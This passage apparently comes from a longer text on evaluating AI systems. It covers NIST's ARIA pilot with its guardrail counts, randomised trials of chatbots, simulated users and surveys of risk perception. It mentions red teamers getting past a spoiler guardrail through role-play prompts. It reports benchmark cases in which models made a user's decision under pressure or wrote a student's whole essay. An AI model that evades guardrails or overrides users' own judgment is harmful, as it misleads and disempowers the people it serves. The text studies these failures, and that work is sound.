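- **Risk assessment** covers whether a risk occurred and whether the application violated a guardrail.
- **Content characterisation** covers the quality of each reply, such as its relevance to the prompt.
- **Dialogue dynamics** covers how the user and the application responded to each other, including signs of over-reliance.
- **Interaction style** covers whether the replies might come across as confident or persuasive.
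- **Dialogue utility** covers whether the conversation was of use to the user.

Annotators assessed risk first. They then rated conversations with a violation on all the other categories, and those without one only on dialogue utility. This saves a lot of work, but it limits what researchers can learn about the causes of harm. If annotators rate the confidence of an application's replies only when it has broken a rule, researchers can't check whether it sounds less confident when it hasn't.

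NIST did not tell the annotators whether a conversation came from a script, an attacker or an ordinary user. An annotator who knew that a red teamer had written the prompts might look harder for violations. The blinding was imperfect, as Schwartz and colleagues concede, because many attacks are easy to recognise, such as a request to recite a season finale as a bedtime story.

Seven annotators produced 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. Of these, 964 were risk assessments by four annotators, or nearly two per dialogue. Another 391 concerned dialogue utility, 100 interaction style, 65 content characterisation and 62 dialogue dynamics. The design called for a utility rating of every dialogue, but with only 391 for 508 dialogues, at least 117 had none. There is therefore less evidence on whether the applications were useful than on whether they broke the rules.

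### The guardrail counts before and after calibration

NIST gives two sets of answers on whether an application violated its guardrail, one from before calibration and one from after.

| Answer | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No answer, because of the reply to an earlier question | 223 | none listed |
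| "Yes" as a share of definite answers | 29% | 18% |

The first column counts annotators' judgements, since it adds up to 964, the number of risk assessments. A dialogue that two annotators read therefore appears twice. The violation rate also depends on the denominator. The 185 violations are 29% of the definite answers, 25% of the definite and undetermined answers combined, and 19% of all 964 assessments.

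Schwartz and colleagues planned to calibrate the annotators through discussion. Annotators would meet regularly to talk through difficult cases, and a formal review would settle disagreements by consensus. Where the annotators could not agree, the team would record their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote, to keep information about why the case was difficult.

The two rates may describe different sets of conversations, so the difference between them doesn't show that the annotators were too strict at first and that discussion corrected them. The second column has only 267 decisions, and NIST's table does not give their unit. Even if each decision concerns a different dialogue, 241 of the 508 dialogues have no calibrated decision.

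The rate could fall without anybody changing their mind. In a made-up case, two annotators read the same 100 dialogues. They both answer "yes" for 15, both answer "no" for 55, and split on 30. That makes 60 "yes" answers out of 200, or 30%. If the team drops the 30 disputed dialogues, 15 violations remain among 70, or 21%. If the annotators instead discuss the disputed dialogues and settle 27 of the 30 as "no", the rate falls to 18%. One would need the before and after answers for the same dialogues to tell which happened in the pilot.

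Both percentages pool different applications and scenarios and mix attacks with ordinary use, so neither estimates how often a member of the public would encounter a violation. Adding red-teaming sessions would probably raise the rate even if the applications stayed the same.

Separate rates for each application would be more meaningful but very uncertain. If the 508 dialogues were spread evenly over seven applications and three levels, each application would have about 24 at each level. An application with no violations in 24 dialogues could still have a true violation rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. The pilot was deliberately small, and Schwartz and colleagues expected a full evaluation to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers.

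### From spoilers to dangerous secrets

In the June 2024 draft of the plan, TV Spoilers stood in for access to dangerous biological materials, among other things. A question about *Friends* is a distant proxy for that, but the two tasks share a structure. In both, an application has to recognise protected information when a user asks for it indirectly, keep refusing when the user rewords the request, and still answer innocent questions. If a user can get a chatbot to reveal a finale through role-play, the same method might work on other protected information.

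But developers train their models specifically to refuse help with weapons, and may add separate filters for such requests, whereas few worry about TV spoilers. In the pilot, each team had to build its own spoiler guardrail, so the test measured that guardrail. A model could reveal spoilers and still refuse to discuss pathogens, or the reverse.

The users' motives differ too. A viewer avoiding spoilers wants the guardrail to work, while someone looking for a pathogen is trying to get past it. Red teaming imitates attempts to get past a guardrail, but field testing of TV Spoilers doesn't. Harm also builds up differently, because a single sentence can spoil a series, while a weapon may take many correct steps. An application that reveals one of those steps may have done little harm or a great deal.

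Passing or failing a spoiler test is therefore weak evidence of how an application handles dangerous information. It is probably better evidence of how well the application follows the ordinary rules that companies add to chatbots, such as not revealing one customer's orders to another. Waters, who co-wrote the ARIA plan, warns in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation* that a poorly chosen proxy can lead people to optimise for the wrong outcome. Evaluators could test the link by measuring, under secure conditions, how readily each of ten applications reveals spoilers and how readily it reveals hazardous information. If the two rankings had little in common, the proxy would be of little use for that risk.

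Meal Planner has a different weakness. It stands in for unequal performance across groups of users, but a violation rate for all users together doesn't measure inequality. A planner that gets 20% of meals wrong for everyone has a high rate and no disparity, while one that gets 2% wrong for most people and 10% wrong for those who keep halal has a much lower rate but fails that group five times as often. To detect such a disparity, evaluators need to recruit enough testers from each group and compare the groups' rates.

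Of the three scenarios, Pathfinder tests its risk most directly, because a false statement about a train is itself a confident falsehood. It is uncertain whether an application that is accurate about trains is also accurate about medicines.

### Whether recruited testers behave like users

Open recruitment works well for red teaming of television plots because anyone who watches television can attempt it. It works less well for risks where the likely attacker has a doctorate or several months to work on the attack. If a guardrail survives a few hours of attack by volunteers, that is real evidence that it works, but weaker evidence than if it had survived a determined expert.

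The field testing plan was to use volunteers from the federal government, who may be more careful than the average user or more used to official forms. A larger problem is that the task was partly make-believe. The instructions began with "Suppose", and a volunteer with no dietary restrictions could invent one. Someone pretending to have coeliac disease has no reason to check the sauce for flour, as someone who has it might. But the instructions also told testers which failure to avoid, which may have made them more alert than they would be at home. These two effects bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody can say in advance which is larger.

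Each application also had to return to the same starting state before a new session, so it could not adapt to a user from one session to the next. This keeps the tests comparable, but they can't show how people's behavior changes with repeated use. For example, people who checked a chatbot's first recipe carefully may hardly check its fiftieth. Schwartz and colleagues left long-term study for future work.

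Field testers still chose their own meals and asked in their own words, which a script could not reproduce. A future round could come much closer to real use by recruiting people who have the dietary restriction, letting them plan a week of meals, and asking them afterwards what they cooked. This would cost more, and an ethics board would want somebody to check the recipes first.

### What NIST has still to validate

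In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues treat the validity of the proxies as an open question to examine in each evaluation series, along with the validity of the guardrails, the annotation scheme and CoRIx, the index that combines the results into scores. The pilot report gives "validity" scores, but these measure how well an application's output met the requirements for its intended use. A high score does not show whether TV Spoilers measures the protection of secrets.

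NIST also plans to work out how uncertain its scores are and to test a wider range of contexts. Comparisons between applications would be premature until the uncertainty is known, so *Branching Out* (2025), a paper that uses the pilot's data, does not rank the models. On 18 September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* by Jensen, Przybocki and colleagues, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation.

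In the pilot, NIST decided which questions measured which construct only after testing was over, a step it calls the crosswalk. It plans to do this at the design stage in future, when missing questions can still be added. The field questionnaire, for example, asks testers whether they trust the application and can rely on it, but not whether they checked anything it told them. An evaluator who later wanted to measure over-reliance would have answers about trust but none about checking.

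## Controlled trials with people, and simulated users in their place

Everyone in ARIA's field tests used an AI application, so the results can't show how the same people would have done without one. If a tenth of the testers had ended up with a meal that broke their diet, there would be no way to tell whether a cookbook would have led to more such meals or fewer. A randomised controlled trial allows that comparison by assigning people at random to use the AI or do without it.

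### What random assignment adds

Suppose a pharmacy finds that customers who ask its chatbot about their medicines make more mistakes than customers who don't. The chatbot may be giving bad advice, but people who take many medicines are probably more likely to consult it, and they would make more mistakes anyway. If the pharmacy instead tosses a coin to decide whether each customer gets the chatbot, the two groups will be alike on average in age, health, caution and everything else, including things nobody recorded. Any difference in mistakes beyond what chance would produce is then due to the chatbot.

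The effect is the difference in mean outcome between the groups:

effect = mean outcome with the AI − mean outcome without it

The estimate would come out differently with other customers, so researchers also calculate its standard error:

standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome in the groups with and without the AI, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in those groups. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect.

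Suppose 200 customers use the chatbot and 200 use a printed leaflet, and 15% of the chatbot group and 10% of the leaflet group choose a dangerous combination of drugs. The difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 11.5, so the chatbot may have caused serious harm or none. With 2,000 customers in each group and the same percentages, the interval would run from 3 to 7.

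The result also depends on what the comparison group uses. A chatbot could easily be safer than guessing but more dangerous than asking a pharmacist, so the comparison group should do whatever people would do without the chatbot.

### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean and other researchers at Oxford ran a trial of this kind with 1,298 members of the public, which they released in 2025 and later published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial used ten written descriptions of medical situations. For each one they read, participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some had help from a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group could use any source they liked.

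When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, but named a relevant condition more often, in about 47% of cases.

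Most of the models' medical knowledge therefore did not reach the participants' decisions. A benchmark would have missed this because the evaluator enters the whole case at once, while a patient may leave out an important symptom or ignore the right suggestion. The control group, who used their own sources, did better than the 34.5% achieved with the models. Without that comparison, 34.5% might look like a modest benefit from the models.

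The participants were imagining an illness. Someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or might panic. Developers have since replaced all three models. A newer model might ask better questions, but only another trial with people could show whether participants' decisions improve.

### Felt speed and measured speed

Software developers can estimate how much faster they work with AI, and a trial can check whether they are right. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran such a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether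 they could use AI on each task. This design largely compares each developer's work with AI to their own work without it, which is very useful with only 16 participants.

When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were free not to use it, so the trial measured the effect of allowing AI. Becker and colleagues defined this effect as a percentage change in time:

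S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

A value of −50% would mean that tasks took half as long. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
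| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers thought afterwards that it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in time runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could be slight, but a 20% speedup is well outside the interval.

The raw averages differed by even more, 34%. Judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. Randomisation makes groups equal only on average, and in a small trial such corrections can change the result substantially.

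The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, with forecasts that correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so developers may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though the trial didn't test that explanation.

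The "measured" times were also reported by the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. The researchers checked many of these times against the recordings. The study therefore compared times noted task by task with an overall impression given at the end. Evaluations that rely on a closing questionnaire collect only the impression. If a hospital asks its doctors whether an AI assistant saves time or catches errors, their answers could be wrong even about whether it helps or hinders.

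Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing the slowdown to all programming. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were old and large, averaging over a million lines of code. AI may be much more helpful to someone starting a small project or reading unfamiliar code.

### The follow-up with newer tools

The slowdown did not reappear in a second trial, which METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI changed the time taken by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). Both estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero.

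METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. The trial therefore lost many of the cases in which AI would have helped most. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Agents also made time harder to measure, since a developer can work on something else while an agent runs.

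This kind of selection can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to one hour but leaves the other five unchanged. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only one such task among six, and the measured saving falls to about 8%. Random assignment can't correct this because the developer withheld the tasks before they could be assigned.

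METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially, and by more than the raw data suggest. This conclusion is reasonable, but it relies partly on developers' own accounts, which the first trial showed can be very inaccurate.

In a later survey, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported change in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The two figures can differ because people may use AI for many tasks of little value, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported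 the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

The survey's results may differ from the trials' partly because the tools have improved and partly because of who answered. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well have been more likely to reply.

### Chatbots, loneliness and dependence

The developers' trial measured a result within hours, but emotional dependence takes longer to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers were from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

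Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three kinds of chatbot with three kinds of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. People talked about anything they liked, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as how history had shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

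After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than users of text. The coefficients for loneliness were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one, on a scale from 1 to 4. For dependence they were −0.07 and −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5. The advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot for longer each day. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones (0.03) but less dependence (−0.06). These average effects are small, though a few people could still have changed a lot.

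Heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but this is weaker evidence of harm. Participants were assigned a chatbot at random but chose how long to talk to it, and their daily averages ranged from about one minute to nearly 28. Long sessions may make people lonelier, but people who are becoming lonelier for other reasons may also talk for longer. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which can't account for changes during the study, such as a relationship ending in the second week. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign the number of minutes as well.

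The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Across all conditions, people became a little less lonely over the four weeks and spent a little less time with others. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could have caused both changes. The trial can compare voice with text, but it can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people more or less lonely. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline already included any change during that week.

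### How a language model plays the user

A simulated user is a language model that plays the part of a person in a test conversation with a chatbot. The evaluator gives the model a persona, such as a 58-year-old with diabetes who is short of money, and a goal, such as finding out whether she can stop taking a tablet. The chatbot does not see the persona. The model writes the first message, and the two take turns until the goal is met or the conversation reaches a set length.

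An evaluator can run thousands of these conversations overnight, repeat them after every change to the chatbot, and include emergencies without endangering anyone. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots, uses this method. For a diabetes and lifestyle chatbot based in Kenya, the evaluators combined ten personas with 15 to 55 scenarios. In some scenarios, the user mentions an emergency symptom while asking a routine question about diet or exercise. Conversations had up to ten exchanges, and the evaluators ran each one four times with each of two underlying models.

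Repeated runs with simulated patients show how much the chatbot's behaviour varies when the situation stays the same. With real patients, an evaluator would struggle to separate variation in the chatbot from variation in the people. But the simulated patients may all share a habit that real patients lack, and extra runs would only measure the chatbot's response to that habit more precisely.

### How closely simulated users match people

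In the Oxford trial, the researchers also had language models play the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, and their results didn't predict the failures with people. An evaluator who had used only simulation would have been too optimistic about the medical advice.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a much broader comparison, between 451 people and 31 simulators. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or return a purchase, for example. A language model normally plays the customer. In this study, people and simulators both played the customer on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8%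 of conversations.

The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to give their name, email address and order number immediately, while a person might write only that they needed help with a return. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it simulated a customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. When something went wrong, simulators often politely tried another approach, while a real customer would complain.

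To score such differences, Zhou and colleagues used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. For a behaviour with rate M in the simulator and H in people, it is

Dice = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H)

A perfect match gives 100. For GPT-4o's politeness, the formula gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. A combined index covers four groups of behaviours, how closely the agent's success rates matched, and how closely the simulators' ratings of the agent matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100 on this index. Separate groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7.

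More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating people. Four models trained specifically for user simulation or human-like behaviour scored lower than most of the general models. In a small test with 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. Some of its behaviour became more human-like, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The participants were playing a part, since none of them really wanted to return anything. The benchmark's automatic success check is also imperfect. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the check had marked as failures. They may have accepted a good alternative solution, or believed the agent when it had changed the wrong order. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is still valid by the benchmark's measure of success, because the same check scored both.

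### Whose behaviour a simulator reproduces

A simulator can match one group of users better than another. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. Among the American participants, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged across difficulty levels, the simulated success rates were off by 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would have missed much of the problem for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

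The choice of simulator also affected the success rate. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did, so a developer could report an improvement of nearly nine points without changing the agent.

Simulated runs didn't always overstate the agent's success with people. On tasks where it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants. Chance probably explains part of this gap, because an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Because the errors go in both directions, an evaluator can't correct simulated scores by subtracting a constant.

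Simulators also produce too little variety. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients with real respondents who had the same total score on a symptom questionnaire. Two real people can reach the same total with very different symptoms, such as insomnia in one and guilt in the other, but the simulated patients were more alike. They remained less varied than the real respondents even with larger models, different prompts and published personas. Giving the model a real person's symptom profile to put into words restored half to two thirds of the variation in interviews. Missing variety matters for risk because the patients a chatbot harms may be unusual ones.

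### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users on a large scale to test how models treat people. Its 809 metrics cover psychological, physical and social effects, including those on learning, emotional dependence, privacy and financial advice. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as discouraging them from seeing friends. A model passes if it shows the desirable behaviour or avoids the harmful one.

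Some constructs came from an open call to researchers and other experts, who had to justify each proposal with evidence and give examples. The rest came from existing benchmarks and lists of harms. Claude Opus 5 drafted the metrics, and experts on the project revised, merged or removed them. Affected communities could also respond to the call, but the team particularly sought known experts and organisations, so the constructs largely reflect what professionals think is good for users.

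For each metric, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in conversations of up to six turns. It was given a persona, a goal, a hidden instruction to bring out a failure, and planned moves such as mentioning a deadline at turn three. The planned moves made repeated conversations more comparable. In a test, disagreement between runs about which of the scenario's objectives had come up was 18.9% without them and 6.1% with them.

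A six-turn conversation can reveal behavior that a single question can't. In one, GPT-5.6 Terra gave a user a sensible list of considerations for comparing two jobs, but when the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it wrote, "Turn down this offer." In another, a student under deadline pressure asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline, and the model eventually wrote the whole essay.

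An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each behaviour was present in 48,540 conversations with ten models. On average the models passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of the tests for avoiding harmful behaviour. They were worst at supporting learning, where they passed 45.9% and 16.3% respectively. Pass rates for avoiding harmful behaviour ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a much wider range than the 59.2% to 75.1% for desirable behaviour.

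The two sets of metrics test different behaviours, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues point out, so the gap between 68.7% and 53.1% doesn't mean that avoiding harm is harder for models than doing good. The scoring may also widen the gap. If a behaviour has an independent 15% chance of appearing in each of six replies, it has a 62% chance of appearing at least once. A model would then pass 62% of the time if the behaviour were desirable and 38% if it were harmful. The judge's instructions for handling conflicting evidence within a conversation may reduce this effect but are unlikely to remove it.

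The rates also don't show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the simulated user was trying to cause them. Reviewers on the project rated the pressure as significant or extreme in 71% of the conversations they sampled. In the group of metrics about intruding on users' planning, every model failed every test of harmful behaviour. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the scoring before blaming the models.

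Another difficulty is that two of the models under test also helped run the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna judged its own conversations and came second overall, just behind Terra from the same developer. Claude Sonnet 5 served as the simulated user. Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of conversations, and on metrics that several of them had rated, the judge agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. That supports the scoring in general but doesn't rule out a small bias towards particular models. A simple check would be to rerun the benchmark with a judge from a developer that has no models in the ranking.

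Reviewers on the project also rated 81% of a sample of simulated users as somewhat or very realistic. A conversation can seem realistic to an expert and still differ from what people do, as the work on τ-bench shows. No teenagers took part in the teenage versions. Even a perfect simulation would measure only the model's behaviour, because nobody in it can become dependent or fail to learn. Researchers could test whether that behaviour makes people dependent by randomly assigning them to models with high and low scores for encouraging dependence, then measuring their dependence several months later.

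### Cost, ethics and time

Such a trial would be expensive. In the first METR trial, pay came to roughly $74,000 for 246 tasks of about two hours each at $150 an hour, not counting the cost of the researchers who watched and labelled 143 hours of recordings. METR expects these trials to become more expensive as AI improves, because people will need increasingly more time to do the comparison tasks without it.

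Researchers also need people's informed consent, and often the approval of an ethics board. In *Human Subjects Research*, Waters notes that healthcare, education and federally funded research often require this oversight, and recommends the same methods even where they are optional. An ethics board would rightly refuse a trial that gave sick people a chatbot likely to mislead them. The Oxford researchers avoided this problem by giving participants imaginary illnesses, which made the trial less realistic. Using simulated patients avoids the problem entirely.

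Even expensive trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If a chatbot seriously injures one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of recording no such injuries. Harms that develop slowly are also hard to detect. Four weeks may be enough to form a habit, but a pupil who stops practising essay writing may take years to fall behind.

A model may be retired by the time a trial's results appear. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, three months after METR published its first trial, and METR's estimate had changed direction by the following February. Such results are still useful for planning. Because developers misjudged their own speed, for example, evaluators have reason to time people's work with the next model as well. Researchers who keep the tasks, instructions and measurements can also repeat a trial much faster than they could design a new one.

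Simulated users can reduce the amount of testing that needs people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each domain to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. A pharmacy choosing between eight chatbots could use simulated customers to eliminate the five that most often miss a dangerous combination of drugs, then randomly assign volunteers with invented prescriptions to one of the remaining three or to the leaflet. The early rounds should include several simulators and some terse, confused or angry customers, because a chatbot that does badly with one polite simulator might still be the best for real people.

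## Asking the public and experts how they judge AI risks

Researchers use surveys, interviews and panels to study the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet and to learn which harms people would be willing to accept. A randomised trial can show how a chatbot changes people's decisions, but it can't answer either of these questions. Surveys, interviews and panels measure perceived risk, which is how likely or serious people judge a harm to be. People act on these judgements, so a patient who thinks a medical chatbot is dangerous won't use it, and one who thinks it is infallible won't check its answers. Researchers disagree about how well perceived risk reflects actual risk.

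### The psychometric method

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr used statistics on the risks and benefits of common activities to estimate how much risk the public would accept. He assumed that society had found a roughly optimal balance between the two by trial and error. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities such as skiing than from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues doubted his assumptions, and in 1978 they asked people directly how much risk they would accept.

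*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1986) describes the method that grew out of this work. Participants consider many different hazards and rate how risky each one is now, how risky it ought to be and how strictly the government should regulate it. They also rate its characteristics, such as how voluntary and controllable it is, how well people understand it and how much dread it evokes.

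The researchers then average the ratings for each hazard and look for scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that score high on "voluntary", for example, also tend to score high on "controllable" and "well known". Factor analysis replaces these overlapping scales with a few underlying dimensions. With two dimensions, the model is

z(h, j) ≈ a(j) × D(h) + b(j) × U(h)

Here z(h, j) is the average rating of hazard h on scale j, measured in standard deviations from that scale's mean. D(h) and U(h) are the hazard's scores on the two dimensions, and a(j) and b(j), called loadings, show how strongly the scale reflects each dimension. The analysis finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the scales. Researchers then name each dimension after the scales with the largest loadings. In studies of many different hazards, the two main dimensions were dread and how well people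 understand the risk. Several studies also found a third, the number of people exposed.

Among laypeople, dread was the best predictor of perceived risk. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Experts' ratings followed the number of deaths in an average year. Laypeople could estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their ratings of "risk" also reflected factors such as the potential for catastrophe and threats to future generations.

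A made-up example shows how two hazards with the same expected deaths can seem very different. Suppose bad advice from medical chatbots kills 100 people a year, in separate incidents. AI systems that control chemical plants kill nobody in most years, but each year there is a 1% chance of an accident that kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year in both cases, so an expert who judges by annual deaths would rate the two risks equally. On scales from 1 to 7, the public gives the chatbots 2 for dread and 3 for unfamiliarity, and gives the plants 6 and 5. If perceived risk in this group follows the formula

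perceived risk = 0.5 + 0.7 × dread + 0.2 × unfamiliarity

then the chatbots score 2.5 and the plants 5.7.

The public may have good reasons for this. An accident that kills 10,000 people can destroy a town, and it may also show that similar plants are more dangerous than anyone thought. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor. It killed nobody immediately, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer, but it greatly affected the nuclear industry. They suggest that accidents matter partly because people learn from them about future risks. An AI accident without casualties could matter for the same reason if it exposed a flaw in a safeguard that many companies use.

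The dimensions depend on the scales that researchers choose. When Johnson and Tversky asked people how similar hazards were, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual risk scales were very different from theirs. Averages also hide differences between people. In another study, some participants saw the most beneficial activities as the safest, while others saw them as the riskiest. Slovic and colleagues conclude that no single map describes how everyone thinks about risk.

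### How experts and the public rated 71 AI scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, adapted the psychometric method to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from creating many jobs to considering humans a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (how positive or negative the development would be). They also asked about risk to society, but left it out of the analysis because the answers were so similar to those for personal risk. They did not measure dread or unfamiliarity, so the study can't show whether these matter for AI as they do for other hazards.

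The public sample consisted of 1,100 people in Germany, from a panel chosen to match the population. The 119 experts were academics, mostly in Germany, whom the researchers found through journals, conferences and their own contacts. More than half (62) described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
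| Likelihood within ten years | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts considered the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. These differences are more informative than the absolute numbers, because ten more statements about disasters would have lowered the overall value for both groups. The groups largely agreed about which developments would be better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 71 statements. The experts were much less inclined than the public to expect AI to destroy humanity or escape human control, but more inclined to expect it to favour certain groups of people.

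Brauner and colleagues also estimated how each person's average ratings of risk and benefit predicted their rating of overall value:

value = constant + (risk weight × risk) + (benefit weight × benefit)

Benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the public (weights of 0.703 for benefit and −0.361 for risk) and about three times as much for the experts (0.623 and −0.195).

It is tempting to conclude that the public takes a dimmer view of AI because it gives more weight to risk. But suppose we put the public's average ratings, as fractions, into the experts' equation, which has a constant of −0.101:

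−0.101 − (0.195 × 0.347) + (0.623 × −0.052) ≈ −0.20

This is almost exactly the public's actual average of −0.197. The average gap in overall value thus comes almost entirely from how risky and how useful each group thinks the developments would be, and hardly at all from how it combines those two judgments. Explaining the gap therefore mostly means explaining why the public expects more harm and less benefit than experts do.

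People's risk ratings may partly reflect their general feeling about AI. Members of the public who saw more risk also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and the link was weaker among experts (−0.30). A powerful technology can be both risky and useful, so this pattern may arise because people who dislike AI rate it badly on every scale.

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed over 5,000 US adults and over 1,000 experts who had published on AI. The experts were again more optimistic, expecting AI to do more good in medicine, education and the economy than the public did. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) uses this much larger survey as a comparison for its own.

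### Failures that people notice and miss

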